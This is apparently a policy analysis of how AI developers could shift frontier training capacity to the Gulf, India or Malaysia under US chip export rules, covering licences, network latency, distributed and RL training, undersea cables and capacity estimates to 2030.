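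G42 and Core42 lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless BIS renews it. The rule requires them to become US companies by then or apply for approval, but it does not define what becoming a US company would involve. June Park, a political economist interviewed by EnterpriseAM, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the companies' present status rather than restructure them.

The deadline falls before most of Stargate UAE is due to open. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the remaining 800 MW would need about 400,000 chips. If G42 lost its exemption, it could still apply for a licence and expect approval, so the likely harm is delay. At the rates in the Carnegie model, each month of delay to the full 800 MW would cost roughly $360 million to $470 million.

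The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised the company would match in the United States whatever it built in the UAE. That would also limit the American loss. Under a wide coalition, the matching sites would have to meet the conditions. EnterpriseAM reports that Core42 is expanding a New York site from 18 MW to 60 MW and has leased 20 MW in Minneapolis. The two sites would total 80 MW, well short of the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, although Xiao may have meant to count other kinds of investment.

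**Saudi Arabia.** Humain's export licence covers far fewer chips than its plans require. Its first 250 MW would need about 125,000 chips, and the 500 MW site it plans with xAI would need 250,000. Even the 84 MW project it announced with Nvidia in October 2026 would take about 42,000, more than the whole licence. Humain said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for sites in Saudi Arabia and the United States. Only the chips for Saudi Arabia need an export licence, and Humain did not publish how many would go there.

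No larger approval for Humain seems to be public. On 1 December 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) still gave 35,000 as the Saudi figure. However, BIS normally keeps licensing records confidential, and an American company could obtain its own licence, as Microsoft did in the UAE. Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025) describes the planned xAI site as the company's first hub outside the United States, and Nvidia's chief executive has publicly supported the site. The US has therefore approved at least 35,000 chips for Saudi Arabia, but that figure is weak evidence of how many xAI could install there.

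The licence is also less secure than the UAE's status. Park told EnterpriseAM that the US can revoke the licence for a specific product or user. She thinks part of the difference may come from the UAE's closer defence ties and from the BIS export control officer stationed there, who makes it easier for American officials to check compliance.

**Qatar.** In November 2026 the US approved 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar, more than eight times Humain's allowance. Up to 200,000 will go to data centres owned by American companies, and the rest will go to QAI, Qatar's state-owned AI company. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the American-owned sites would need about 400 MW and QAI about 200 MW.

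Approval for Qatar shows that an estimate of leakage limited to the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and India could miss a good deal of capacity, though Qatar may not have the buildings and power ready. Israel could also become a significant outside host. Nvidia said its partners plan to use more than 200,000 of its processors there by 2030, which would need at least 200 MW.

American companies would get four-fifths of the chips in the reported UAE plan and up to two-thirds of those approved for Qatar. An American developer displaced by British conditions would therefore get chips in the Gulf more easily than a French one, which might have to apply for a licence or rent from an approved company.

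**India.** Chip rules restrict India less than any other host in the table. BIS moved it into Country Group A:5 in 2018, and the licence requirement exempts A:5 countries except the UAE, which BIS named separately. Reliance can therefore buy chips for Jamnagar without a licence, as can a foreign developer building its own site in India. Power lines and land are the main limits on leakage to India. India could lose this exemption, because the November rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries with a high risk of diverting chips to China, but it is not on the present list.

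Malaysia is on that list, with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any of the five. When reviewing applications, BIS considers the effect on US security, the country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement, so a Malaysian operator cannot assume it will get its chips.

American companies do not face this uncertainty. The requirement does not apply to recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. According to the National Law Review, each report must name the companies involved and give the destination, the product, the number of chips and their processing performance.

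Google or OpenAI could therefore put 100,000 chips in its own Johor data centre without a licence. Most leading developers are American, so the rule does little to stop the most likely form of leakage, in which an existing American developer builds or rents a site abroad. It is more of an obstacle to a European or Asian rival that wants to expand in Malaysia.

Many sites in Johor belong to non-American companies, so it also matters whether an American developer can rent one. The National Law Review describes the exemption as covering cases where the recipient *or* the end user is American. Read literally, that would include a Malaysian operator that buys chips for an American tenant. For the UAE, BIS requires the recipient *and* all end users to be approved. An operator would probably want BIS to confirm the broader reading before relying on it to order tens of thousands of chips.

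### Who might leave Malaysia's data centres

The November rule also covers remote use of chips. A supplier now needs a licence for any data centre that it knows will give companies based in China or another embargoed country access to more than a set amount of computing. TechCrunch calculated that this threshold equals the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Those chips and their servers would draw only about 1 MW, far too little for a frontier training run.

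The control applies to existing data centres as well as new ones. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that operators already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to keep serving those customers. At least one customer, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has already cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

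If Chinese tenants give up space in Johor, American developers would have more partly vacant data halls available, perhaps with chips already installed. A rule aimed at China could make it easier for a while to move training from allied countries to Malaysia. Over a longer period it might make this harder, because operators that had counted on Chinese customers may build less. Which effect is larger depends on how much of Johor's capacity Chinese companies rent and how large the rented blocks are.

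Malaysia has been tightening its own rules too. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for American AI chips entering or leaving the country, as Wong reported in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would also have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use. A developer that moved from Britain to Johor only to avoid reporting its chips would gain very little.

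### Access that can change

The US has changed its chip policy several times since January 2025. It published a worldwide licensing system, then announced four months later that it would not enforce it. In November 2025 it approved the first large sales to Gulf companies. In July 2026 it exempted named companies in the UAE, and in November it restricted Malaysia. BIS issued the July rule without advance notice or public comment, and it took effect the same day.

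A data centre lasts much longer than any of these policies has. In the Carnegie model, an owner replaces its chips every four years, so a site first filled in 2027 would need another large shipment in 2031, when the next president will be in office and the rules may have changed. Before the 2026 midterm elections, Democratic lawmakers promised to investigate whether an Abu Dhabi company's purchase of a $500 million stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture had influenced chip approvals. Soliman told EnterpriseAM that he did not expect a full reversal, because American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other.

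This uncertainty probably reduces leakage to the Gulf and Malaysia. A developer considering Britain or Canada also depends on American chip policy, but the US has generally let those countries buy AI chips freely. For some developers, confidence that they can buy the next generation of chips there may outweigh the burden of reporting duties, though it would not discourage them from moving to Texas.

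### A rule that limited where companies could build

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It is the closest precedent for a rule against leakage, although its main aims were to keep chips out of China and to keep frontier AI in the United States and allied countries.

The AI Diffusion Rule put 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and much of western Europe, in a favoured tier. Together with the United States, they resemble the wide coalition. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, India and Malaysia were in a middle tier with limits on chip imports. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes two kinds of approved operator. A *national* validated end user could receive chips up to a limit for each country. A *universal* one could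 build in many countries but faced limits on where it put its computing power.

A company with universal status had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allies, and it could put no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

If an American developer had 4,000 MW of equally efficient chips, at least 3,000 MW would have to be in the United States and the allied countries, including at least 2,000 MW in the United States. The other 1,000 MW could go elsewhere, but no more than 280 MW could go to any one country, so the developer would need at least four countries to use the whole allowance.

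The per-country limit would have been the harder one to meet. A developer would have needed nearly 2.9 GW worldwide to put 200 MW in the UAE, and more than 14 GW to put 1 GW there. xAI would have needed more than 7 GW in total to own a 500 MW site in Saudi Arabia. The limits would have made it hard for all but the largest companies to own a frontier training site in one of these countries.

But because the limits were percentages, a company would have been allowed more capacity abroad as it grew. If all the developers in a wide coalition had 40 GW in total, they could have put up to 10 GW outside it. That is more than the four main outside hosts are likely to have ready for frontier training by 2030. The rule might therefore have spread leakage across more countries and smaller sites without reducing the total much. The smaller size would matter, however, if the sites could not support a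 frontier run.

A narrow coalition could not use the same approach to stop training from moving to Texas. The rule counted the United States and its allies as one area for the 75%, so a developer could move all its British capacity to Texas without using any of its foreign allowance. The requirement to keep half of all computing in the United States would even have encouraged such a move. To prevent this, the coalition would need separate limits for the United States, which only the US government could enforce through chip exports.

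BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so there is no evidence of how much construction its limits would have moved or prevented. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule, and it formally did so with the November 2026 rule. One reason it gave was that the Diffusion Rule would damage relations with the dozens of countries in the lower tiers. This suggests that a wide coalition would have to expect objections from countries like India if it used chip exports to keep training inside the coalition.

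### The threat to tax foreign sites

On 20 November 2026 Trump said that American companies that build AI data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax". He gave no details and said he had not yet told his own officials, according to the Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. His stated reason was that China would otherwise take the data centres.

It is unclear whether he meant a ban or a tax. Business Today's *‘Tremendous tax’* quotes him as saying that the US was "not allowing" the data centres to go abroad, but also that companies could build them if they paid. He named no rate and did not say whether the tax would apply to existing sites. His remarks extended beyond the Gulf. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, citing the BBC, reported that he had singled out Google's plan to invest $15 billion in Finland. Meta and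 Anthropic also have plans in Canada.

The tax was only a threat when the TechRadar article appeared on 23 November, and no bill or order seems to have followed by early December. Congress would probably have to pass a new tax. Also on 23 November, the Commerce Department announced the Qatari approval, with most of the chips going to data centres owned by American companies. The two policies could coexist if the tax were small or had exemptions, but for now the approval is better evidence than the president's remark of what the administration will allow.

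A tax would not have to be especially high to change where developers build. If a 100 MW site costs $5 billion to build and equip, a 7% tax on that amount would cancel the UAE's $350 million cost advantage over the United States, an estimate that assumes no effects from war. An American developer that also avoided the $765 million cost of reporting, security and approval conditions by moving to the UAE would save about $1.1 billion in total, which a 22% tax would cancel.

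For a wide coalition, such a tax would therefore limit leakage, but clumsily, because it would also penalise American developers for building in Finland or Canada, where the coalition's conditions would apply. A better-targeted tax would exempt member states. It would also have to cover rented sites, because G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus and a tax on companies that build abroad might not apply to OpenAI as a tenant.

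The same tax would make it harder for a narrow coalition to attract frontier training at all. A 10% tax on the Finnish site would cost $500 million per 100 MW, probably more than Finland's conditions would. Some American developers would then choose Texas even if Finland imposed no conditions. Their choice would count in the leakage formula as an effect of the tax rather than the conditions, so measured leakage might fall even as Finland lost more capacity.

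The administration could also use export controls, rather than a tax, to restrict American companies' building abroad. BIS could remove them from the UAE list or end their exemption in Malaysia, and the July rule shows how quickly it can act. To stop them building in India or Finland, it would need a wider licence requirement, closer to the worldwide system it has just withdrawn.

### Could Chinese chips fill the gap?

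If the US held back its chips, an outside host might turn to China, where Huawei's Ascend processors are the best-known alternative to Nvidia's. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American export rules, and told companies to confirm first that the supplier had the necessary permissions. An American developer would be taking a serious legal risk by training on them in Riyadh. Large Gulf operators also have a strong commercial reason to avoid them, because they could lose access to Nvidia's chips. Humain has publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment, and G42 promised to divest from the company.

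China also seems to have few good training chips to spare. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would be able to make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Production has probably grown since, but Chinese companies have continued to seek American chips. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the US approved nearly 879,000 chips for them between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. It is unclear how many arrived, and companies may seek licences for more chips than they buy. Still, they would probably seek fewer American chips if Chinese factories had a surplus of equally good ones to export.

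The November rule may make that shortage worse. It requires a licence when Chinese companies order advanced chips from foreign manufacturers, and TSMC and Samsung have halted some shipments while they wait for approval, according to a Financial Times report cited by the same newspaper. Chinese designers will have to rely more on domestic factories, at least until approvals arrive.

Buying chips from other makers is not an easy way around American policy either. EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same US approvals. A developer that changed supplier would also have to adapt its training software and test it on tens of thousands of unfamiliar processors. That could take months, which would be a bigger burden than most siting conditions.

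Chinese chips are more likely to matter for inference and for Chinese developers abroad. Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, and a government can run an openly available model for its ministries without the world's best training cluster. If Chinese production grows quickly, a Chinese developer could eventually train in the Gulf on Chinese chips, where neither the coalition's conditions nor American licences would apply. That seems unlikely to account for much frontier training before about 2028, because Chinese developers need the chips at home.

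## Do latency and network needs keep training close to users?

A developer with power and chips in Abu Dhabi is thousands of kilometres from most of its customers. This distance does little harm to a training run, because the chips in a cluster exchange data with each other, not with users. It matters more when the finished model responds to users, though less than the industry often claims.

Latency, the time a signal takes to arrive, has to be very low inside a training cluster. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes the usual design assumption as single-digit microseconds (millionths of a second) between devices, over links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Latency between a data centre and a distant user is tens or hundreds of milliseconds, at least a thousand times longer.

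The cluster needs such speed because a frontier model is too big for one chip. Developers split each layer of the model across several chips, which have to combine their results before the next layer can start. If a model has 100 layers and each needs two exchanges of 5 µs, the chips spend 1 ms waiting each time the model processes a piece of data. If half the chips were in Abu Dhabi and half in London, each exchange would take at least 27 ms and the wait would exceed five seconds.

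### The distance to users

Light takes about 5 µs to travel a kilometre of optical fibre. London is about 5,500 km from Abu Dhabi in a straight line, so a signal needs at least 27.5 ms to get there and 55 ms for the round trip. Real cables are longer because they follow coastlines and detour between landing points. The lower figure in each cell below assumes a straight line, and the higher one assumes a route 50% longer.

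| From | To London | To Tokyo | To San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | 55–85 ms | 80–120 ms | 130–195 ms |
| Johor | 110–160 ms | 55–80 ms | 135–205 ms |
| Mumbai | 70–110 ms | 65–100 ms | 135–200 ms |

Power Shift Chronicles claims that consumer AI services aim to respond within 50 ms, so inference has to stay near the user. None of the nine routes would meet that target, even if the data travelled in a straight line. But the target seems wrong for most current uses of language models. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* notes that users of current models wait seconds for the first word of an answer. If a Londoner waits two seconds for a chatbot hosted in Britain, moving it to Abu Dhabi would lengthen the wait by about 4%.

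Delay would affect some services more. The experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed gave voice assistants as an example, since people notice pauses in conversation. An AI agent that consults a customer's database in London 200 times during a task would take up to 17 seconds longer if it ran in Abu Dhabi, which is a nuisance in a one-minute task but irrelevant in an hour-long one. Inference for distant customers can therefore move too, with exceptions that depend as much on law as on latency.

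### Splitting a training run between sites

A training run can also span several buildings if the developer chooses carefully which exchanges travel between them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this. Compared with latency within a rack, latency is 7 times as high between racks, 15 times between zones of a building and 30 times between buildings. Meta keeps the most frequent exchanges inside one zone. Between buildings, it uses *data parallelism*, in which groups of chips work on different parts of the training data and combine their proposed changes to the model, called gradients, once per step.

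Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 processors in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 11.3% of the traffic in a multi-building job crosses between buildings, and that 99% of those messages arrive within 85 µs. Meta is preparing to link regions that may be over 200 km apart, because no single location has enough power for the next generation of models.

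Microsoft has already connected two of its largest AI sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* A signal takes at least 11 ms to travel that distance and back. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager describes a network of sites that supports a single training job. Microsoft has not published measurements of how well one pre-training run performs across the two sites.

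Two recent calculations give very different answers about how far apart training sites can be. Epoch AI designed a hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 American sites on a 4,800 km fibre ring, and concluded that it would take at most 5% longer than a run on one campus. Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, simulated two sites and found that the best separation was 10 to 100 km. At 1,000 km, simulated training on H100 chips took about 26 times as long as at 300 metres.

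Their results differ mainly because they assume different amounts of computing between messages. In Epoch AI's design, the sites compute for about five seconds and then combine all their gradients at once, so a delay of 24 ms hardly matters. The simulation sends gradients layer by layer, for a much smaller model from 2020. If a step needs 100 sequential exchanges over 1,000 km, at 10 ms each, they add one second. That makes a five-second step 20% longer, but a 50 ms step 21 times as long.

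Papavasileiou and colleagues work for Corning, which makes optical fibre, and their paper promotes a faster type of fibre. Their results still show what happens when a developer spreads a run across data centres without redesigning it. They also found that distance affects the training of larger models less, which supports Epoch AI's conclusion for frontier runs. Epoch AI also cites a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

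Bandwidth is a bigger problem than delay when training across an ocean. Epoch AI's hypothetical model of 72 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) would need links of 6 million Gbps between sites, 30 times the 200,000 Gbps that MAREA, a transatlantic cable, can carry. For a model of two trillion parameters, about the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, a tenth of MAREA's capacity could carry each set of gradients in 1.6 seconds. If the developer could not overlap that transfer with computing, a five-second training step would take about a third longer.

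A developer can also combine the gradients less often. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google method that lets each site train on its own for a while before the sites exchange updates. Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 Gbps. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for the conventional method. Models trained both ways scored almost the same on benchmarks, 64.1% against 64.4%. But 12 billion parameters is tiny by frontier standards, and no developer has publicly reported training a frontier model this way.

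Most developers would still rather train at one big site. Epoch AI expects companies to split a run only when they can't get enough power in one place, because each extra link can fail and makes the software more complicated. Ordinary cloud customers have less choice, since cloud schedulers usually tie each job to one region, as *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) notes.

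Outside hosts are somewhat more useful for training than the size of their individual sites suggests, because a run can be split across several sites. If the UAE breaks up its 5 GW campus to protect it from missiles, the new sites would probably be within 300 km of each other. At Epoch AI's American prices, 300 km of high-capacity fibre would cost about $18 million, plus roughly $5 million for switches at each site. This is tiny compared with the cost of the chips, so sixteen sites of 250 MW could still support a very large run.

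### Reinforcement learning travels more easily

The methods above apply to *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous data set. Developers then improve the model with *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which it practises tasks and learns from its scores. SemiAnalysis' *RL Systems Mind the Gap* divides an RL system into a generator, an environment and a trainer. For a programming problem, the generator runs the current model to write many attempted solutions. The environment executes each one and scores it by the tests it passes. The trainer uses the attempts and scores to update the model, then sends the new version back to the generator.

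An attempt with its score is called a rollout. Generating rollouts is essentially inference, so it can run on separate groups of chips that never exchange data. Each group needs only a copy of the model, which can be slightly out of date. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) reports that the generators in INTELLECT-2, a decentralised system from the company Prime Intellect, use a model a few updates old while the new one is being sent. The paper also notes that some methods, such as training a small model to imitate a larger one, tolerate much less delay.

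The rollouts are small and the model is large, so most of the traffic runs from the trainer to the generators. Recent systems have greatly reduced this traffic. Many updates in RL are too small to change a parameter at the precision in which the generators store it, so the method in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) leaves those parameters out and still gives the generators an exact copy. *AuroraRL* (2026) reduced the data sent per update by a factor of 79 for an eight-billion-parameter model. With sites joined by links of 1 to 10 Gbps, it came within 9% of the speed of an ideal single data centre.

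Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, already works this way. It ran the RL for its Composer 2 model on three or sometimes four clusters "around the world", according to an employee quoted in Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think*. Fireworks AI supplied the system and has an interest in advertising it, but the claim fits the research results.

The table compares the data that different kinds of work would send over a 10 Gbps link, an ordinary business connection. The figures are new estimates for a model with two trillion parameters at two bytes each. They assume that each token (a word or part of a word) of training text takes four bytes and that AuroraRL's saving would hold at this size.

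| What crosses the link | Size | Time at 10 Gbps | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, 30 trillion tokens | 120 TB | 27 hours | Once |
| Finished model | 4 TB | 53 minutes | Once per version |
| RL update, complete model | 4 TB | 53 minutes | Every update or every few |
| RL update, 79 times smaller | 51 GB | 40 seconds | Every update or every few |
| Pre-training gradients, conventional method | 4 TB | 53 minutes | Every few seconds |

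A developer could therefore pre-train a model entirely in Abu Dhabi with a modest outside connection. Sending the training text in would take about a day, and getting the finished model back would take an hour. Video would take far longer. Only the last row needs a much faster connection, and it applies only if the developer splits pre-training between distant sites.

RL also lets small data centres contribute to frontier training. For example, Khazna's existing sites in the UAE could generate rollouts for a trainer in Texas if they held suitable chips. Epoch AI expects much of the computing in a future 10 GW cluster to go to rollouts and synthetic data instead of pre-training. The share of training that can move to small sites is probably growing.

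### Where cloud companies offered training chips in 2023

If distance matters so little for training, cloud companies can concentrate their best chips in a few places, and the 2023 census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggests they did. The researchers used the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent to list 187 cloud regions in 39 countries as of October 2023. They recorded which of five Nvidia processors each region offered, and interviewed ten experts to help explain the pattern.

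They called the United States, China and 15 other countries the "Compute North" because each had at least one cloud region offering an A100 or H100, the chips most useful for training. Thirteen countries with only the older V100, which is better suited to inference, formed the "Compute South". The rest had no AI processors in the public cloud and formed the "Compute Desert". India was in the North because of a single region with A100s, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia were in the South, and the UAE was in the Desert.

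One explanation from the interviews was that cloud companies put their strongest clusters in the United States because the first large group of AI developers was there. Developers elsewhere could usually send their training to those clusters with little loss of performance, so cloud companies had less reason to build similar ones abroad. V100s were spread more evenly because inference benefits from being near users. The same reasoning now favours the outside hosts, because an American developer can send its training to Abu Dhabi as easily as a European one sent it to Virginia.

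The census is now mainly a baseline. The United States has kept its lead, but the UAE has since moved out of the Desert, with Stargate about to open, and frontier training has shifted towards dedicated campuses such as Abilene, which the census did not cover.

### Other ties to a place

Data laws prevent some organisations from sending their data abroad, whatever the latency. Lehdonvirta and colleagues heard of European and public-sector bodies that wanted to train large models on data that had to stay in Europe. These laws matter less for most frontier pre-training, which relies heavily on public web text, than for inference, where a hospital or bank sends personal records with its questions. The European Commission has recognised Britain, Japan and South Korea as having adequate data protection, but as of 2025 had not recognised the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia or India. A European company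 can still send personal data to those four countries under contracts with extra safeguards. The evidence that such laws attract data centres is mixed.

**Undersea cables.** Most traffic between Europe and the Gulf, India or south-east Asia passes through a few cables in the Red Sea. In February 2024 three of them broke, probably when a cargo ship that the Houthis had attacked dragged its anchor across them, and repairs took months. In September 2025 further cuts near Jeddah slowed connections in the UAE, India and Pakistan, and Microsoft warned its cloud customers of delays. Cables in the Gulf must pass through or near waters that Iran can threaten.

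A cable cut would not stop a training run inside one cluster, because the chips would still be connected to each other and have power and data. The developer would lose remote control for a while, or have to copy its saved progress over a slower route. Services for users are more exposed. If traffic from Abu Dhabi to London had to go east through Singapore, Tokyo and California, the round trip would take at least 280 ms instead of 55, and the surviving cables would be crowded. Services run from Johor for customers in Japan or California are less exposed, because their traffic travels along the Pacific side of Asia. RL spread between continents would be disrupted more than training in one cluster but less than user services, as generators cut off from the trainer would work with an increasingly outdated model.

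Training or running a model abroad creates a security risk because its weights (parameters) have to be on machines there. Splitting the work across sites creates more copies. In reinforcement learning, each site that generates rollouts needs the complete model, so a run on four clusters exposes it in four places, perhaps under four governments.

Limiting a site's outgoing traffic can help against remote theft. A thief could copy a 4 TB model in under an hour over a 10 Gbps connection, but would need 37 days if outgoing traffic were capped at 10 Mbps. A site that only generates rollouts could work within that cap, since it could still send back more than two million 10,000-token rollouts a day as plain text. The cap would be too low for a site that trains the model and sends it to others. It also wouldn't stop someone from walking out with a disk or a host government from seizing the machines.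 Generating rollouts and pre-training both put complete weights on site, so developers worried about either threat would prefer to generate rollouts in the Gulf rather than pre-train there only if the model involved were less valuable.

**Staff.** Researchers can start and monitor a run from San Francisco, but technicians have to be on site. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 processors has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. In a smaller run, hardware caused 78% of interruptions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that some data centre developers in the Middle East have changed their rules on in-person work since the war with Iran. Software engineers can adapt to such changes more easily than technicians who replace broken servers.

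Owners also want sites that can do more than train models. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the Wisconsin and Atlanta sites as designed to switch between pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and other work. An owner might use new chips for training at first, then move them to inference when better ones arrive. A remote site that could only train would be worth less. This favours Johor and Mumbai, which are close to many users, and the UAE, which is near enough to serve South Asia, the Middle East and much of Europe for most purposes.

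### Which conditions would also move services

Conditions that apply only to large training runs, such as advance notice, a safety evaluation before the run or an order to halt it, would mainly push pre-training abroad. The developer could pre-train in Texas or Abu Dhabi, send the finished model back in an hour and keep serving British customers from Britain, with no change that users would notice.

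For RL, the effect would depend on how the government defined a training run. If the definition covered only the trainer, a developer could move the trainer abroad and keep generating rollouts in Britain, so relatively few megawatts of computing would move. If it included rollouts, the developer might move those too, and could run them at almost any site with suitable chips and a decent connection.

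Conditions on every large site, such as a security standard, inspections or chip counts, would also affect inference, so some services would leave along with the training. If the coalition were narrow, they would probably move to the United States, because a round trip between London and northern Virginia takes roughly 60 to 90 ms, a delay few chatbot users would notice. If the coalition were wide, they would have to move further away, and voice services and work with regulated data would mostly stay. Site-wide conditions therefore put more capacity at risk of leaving than conditions on training runs do, although they discourage companies from swapping workloads between existing sites.

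## How large could the flow be by 2030?

There seems to be no published estimate of how much training capacity siting conditions would push abroad. The Carnegie model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimates the value of a data centre in each of ten countries, but it does not predict how many developers would move between them. The estimate below is therefore new. Many of its inputs are judgements, so it is more useful for showing which limits matter than for giving a single figure.

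To move a site, a developer has to want to leave, find a powered building that nobody else has taken, and get chips that the US allows into the country. The scarcest of these sets the limit:

**flow to a host = the smallest of: (1) the capacity developers want to move there, (2) the host's uncommitted powered capacity, (3) the capacity its licensed chips can fill**

Suppose developers want to move 1,000 MW to a country with 600 MW of spare powered space and licences for 200,000 chips. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the licences cover 400 MW, so 400 MW moves. If the US doubled the number of licensed chips, the flow would rise only to 600 MW, because the country would have no more powered space.

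### Why announced totals overstate leakage

Most of the capacity planned in the Gulf and India is unrelated to a coalition. In *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) forecast more than 6 GW of operating data centres in the Middle East by 2030. If siting conditions elsewhere raised the total from 6 GW to 6.5 GW, only the extra 0.5 GW would be leakage.

Announcements also probably overstate the shift away from the United States. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) adds up the AI clusters recorded by Epoch AI. Outside China, the United States had 83% of the computing power running in July 2025, the EU 5% and all other countries 12%. With planned clusters included, the American share falls to 54% in 2030 and the other countries' share rises to 43%.

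Two-thirds of those other countries' total appears only in 2030, and that year's figure includes some projects with no stated date. The group also mixes potential coalition members, such as Britain and Japan, with the Gulf states. The list covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, so a few very large announcements can change the shares greatly.

Customs records are a better guide to where chips end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. That is more than the 11% implied by the Carnegie figures, which count known clusters, but far less than announcements suggest.

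### How much capacity there might be

Epoch AI considers more than 100 GW of AI data-centre capacity worldwide plausible by 2030, with more than 50 GW in the United States. The US figure is based on a half share of the world total. If the country kept its present 72% share, it would have 72 GW of a 100 GW total.

Epoch AI estimated that the world had about 30 GW of AI data centre capacity at the end of 2025. It multiplied the number of AI chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. To reach 100 GW in five years, companies would have to add an average of 14 GW a year.

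They seem to be building at about that rate already. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling and other overheads. An earlier list of 86 sites covered 44% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the longer list covers the same share of power, worldwide AI data centre capacity is about 46 GW now. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the longer list should cover a larger share.

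Growth could also speed up. Epoch AI finds that new computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At those rates, the power needed for new chips would grow about 1.8-fold a year, and the total would reach 100 GW around the end of 2027. Shortages of power equipment make that pace hard to sustain, so the estimate for 2030 stays at 100 GW.

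Only part of this capacity would train frontier models. AI companies currently divide their power roughly equally between training, experiments and inference, according to Epoch AI. The low estimates below count a third of American capacity as frontier training, while the high estimates also include experiments, for a total of two-thirds, because developers often run them on the same clusters.

### What the members could lose

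The members of a narrow coalition have few frontier sites. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database are all American, and the largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW. The next table estimates how much frontier-scale capacity the main potential members would have by the end of 2030 if no conditions were imposed. The low column assumes that most plans are delayed, and the high column assumes that nearly all succeed.

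| Country | Evidence | Low (MW) | High (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | A planned 1 GW campus with Emirati backing | 300 | 1,000 |
| Norway | 230 MW at Narvik, with another 290 MW possible | 200 | 500 |
| Britain | Stargate UK on hold; a 720 MW site due for completion in 2036 | 100 | 500 |
| Finland | Google's planned $15 billion investment | 200 | 400 |
| Canada | Plans by Meta and Anthropic | 200 | 1,000 |
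| Australia | A planned gigawatt-scale project; no large cluster known to be running | 0 | 1,000 |
| Japan and South Korea | An allowance, not a count of projects | 0 | 600 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The Finnish figure assumes that Google spends the whole sum on AI sites that cost the same per megawatt as Stargate UAE, about $38 million. The table leaves out the EU's planned "gigafactories", up to five sites with about 100,000 chips each. Construction has not begun, and the sites would probably stay in Europe whatever the conditions because they are a European public initiative.

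As a rough check, an 18% share of 100 GW would give all countries other than the United States and China 18 GW. If the narrow coalition had half of that and used a third of its share for training, it would have 3 GW of training capacity, in the middle of the range.

Recent events in Norway show that a country can lose a developer without losing capacity. Converge Digest reported that Stargate Norway was originally planned as a 230 MW campus near Narvik, with OpenAI as a customer. According to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, Microsoft will instead rent more than 30,000 of Nvidia's Rubin processors there. If OpenAI had left because of siting conditions, Norway would still have kept the campus's capacity, so the capacity lost in the leakage formula would be zero.

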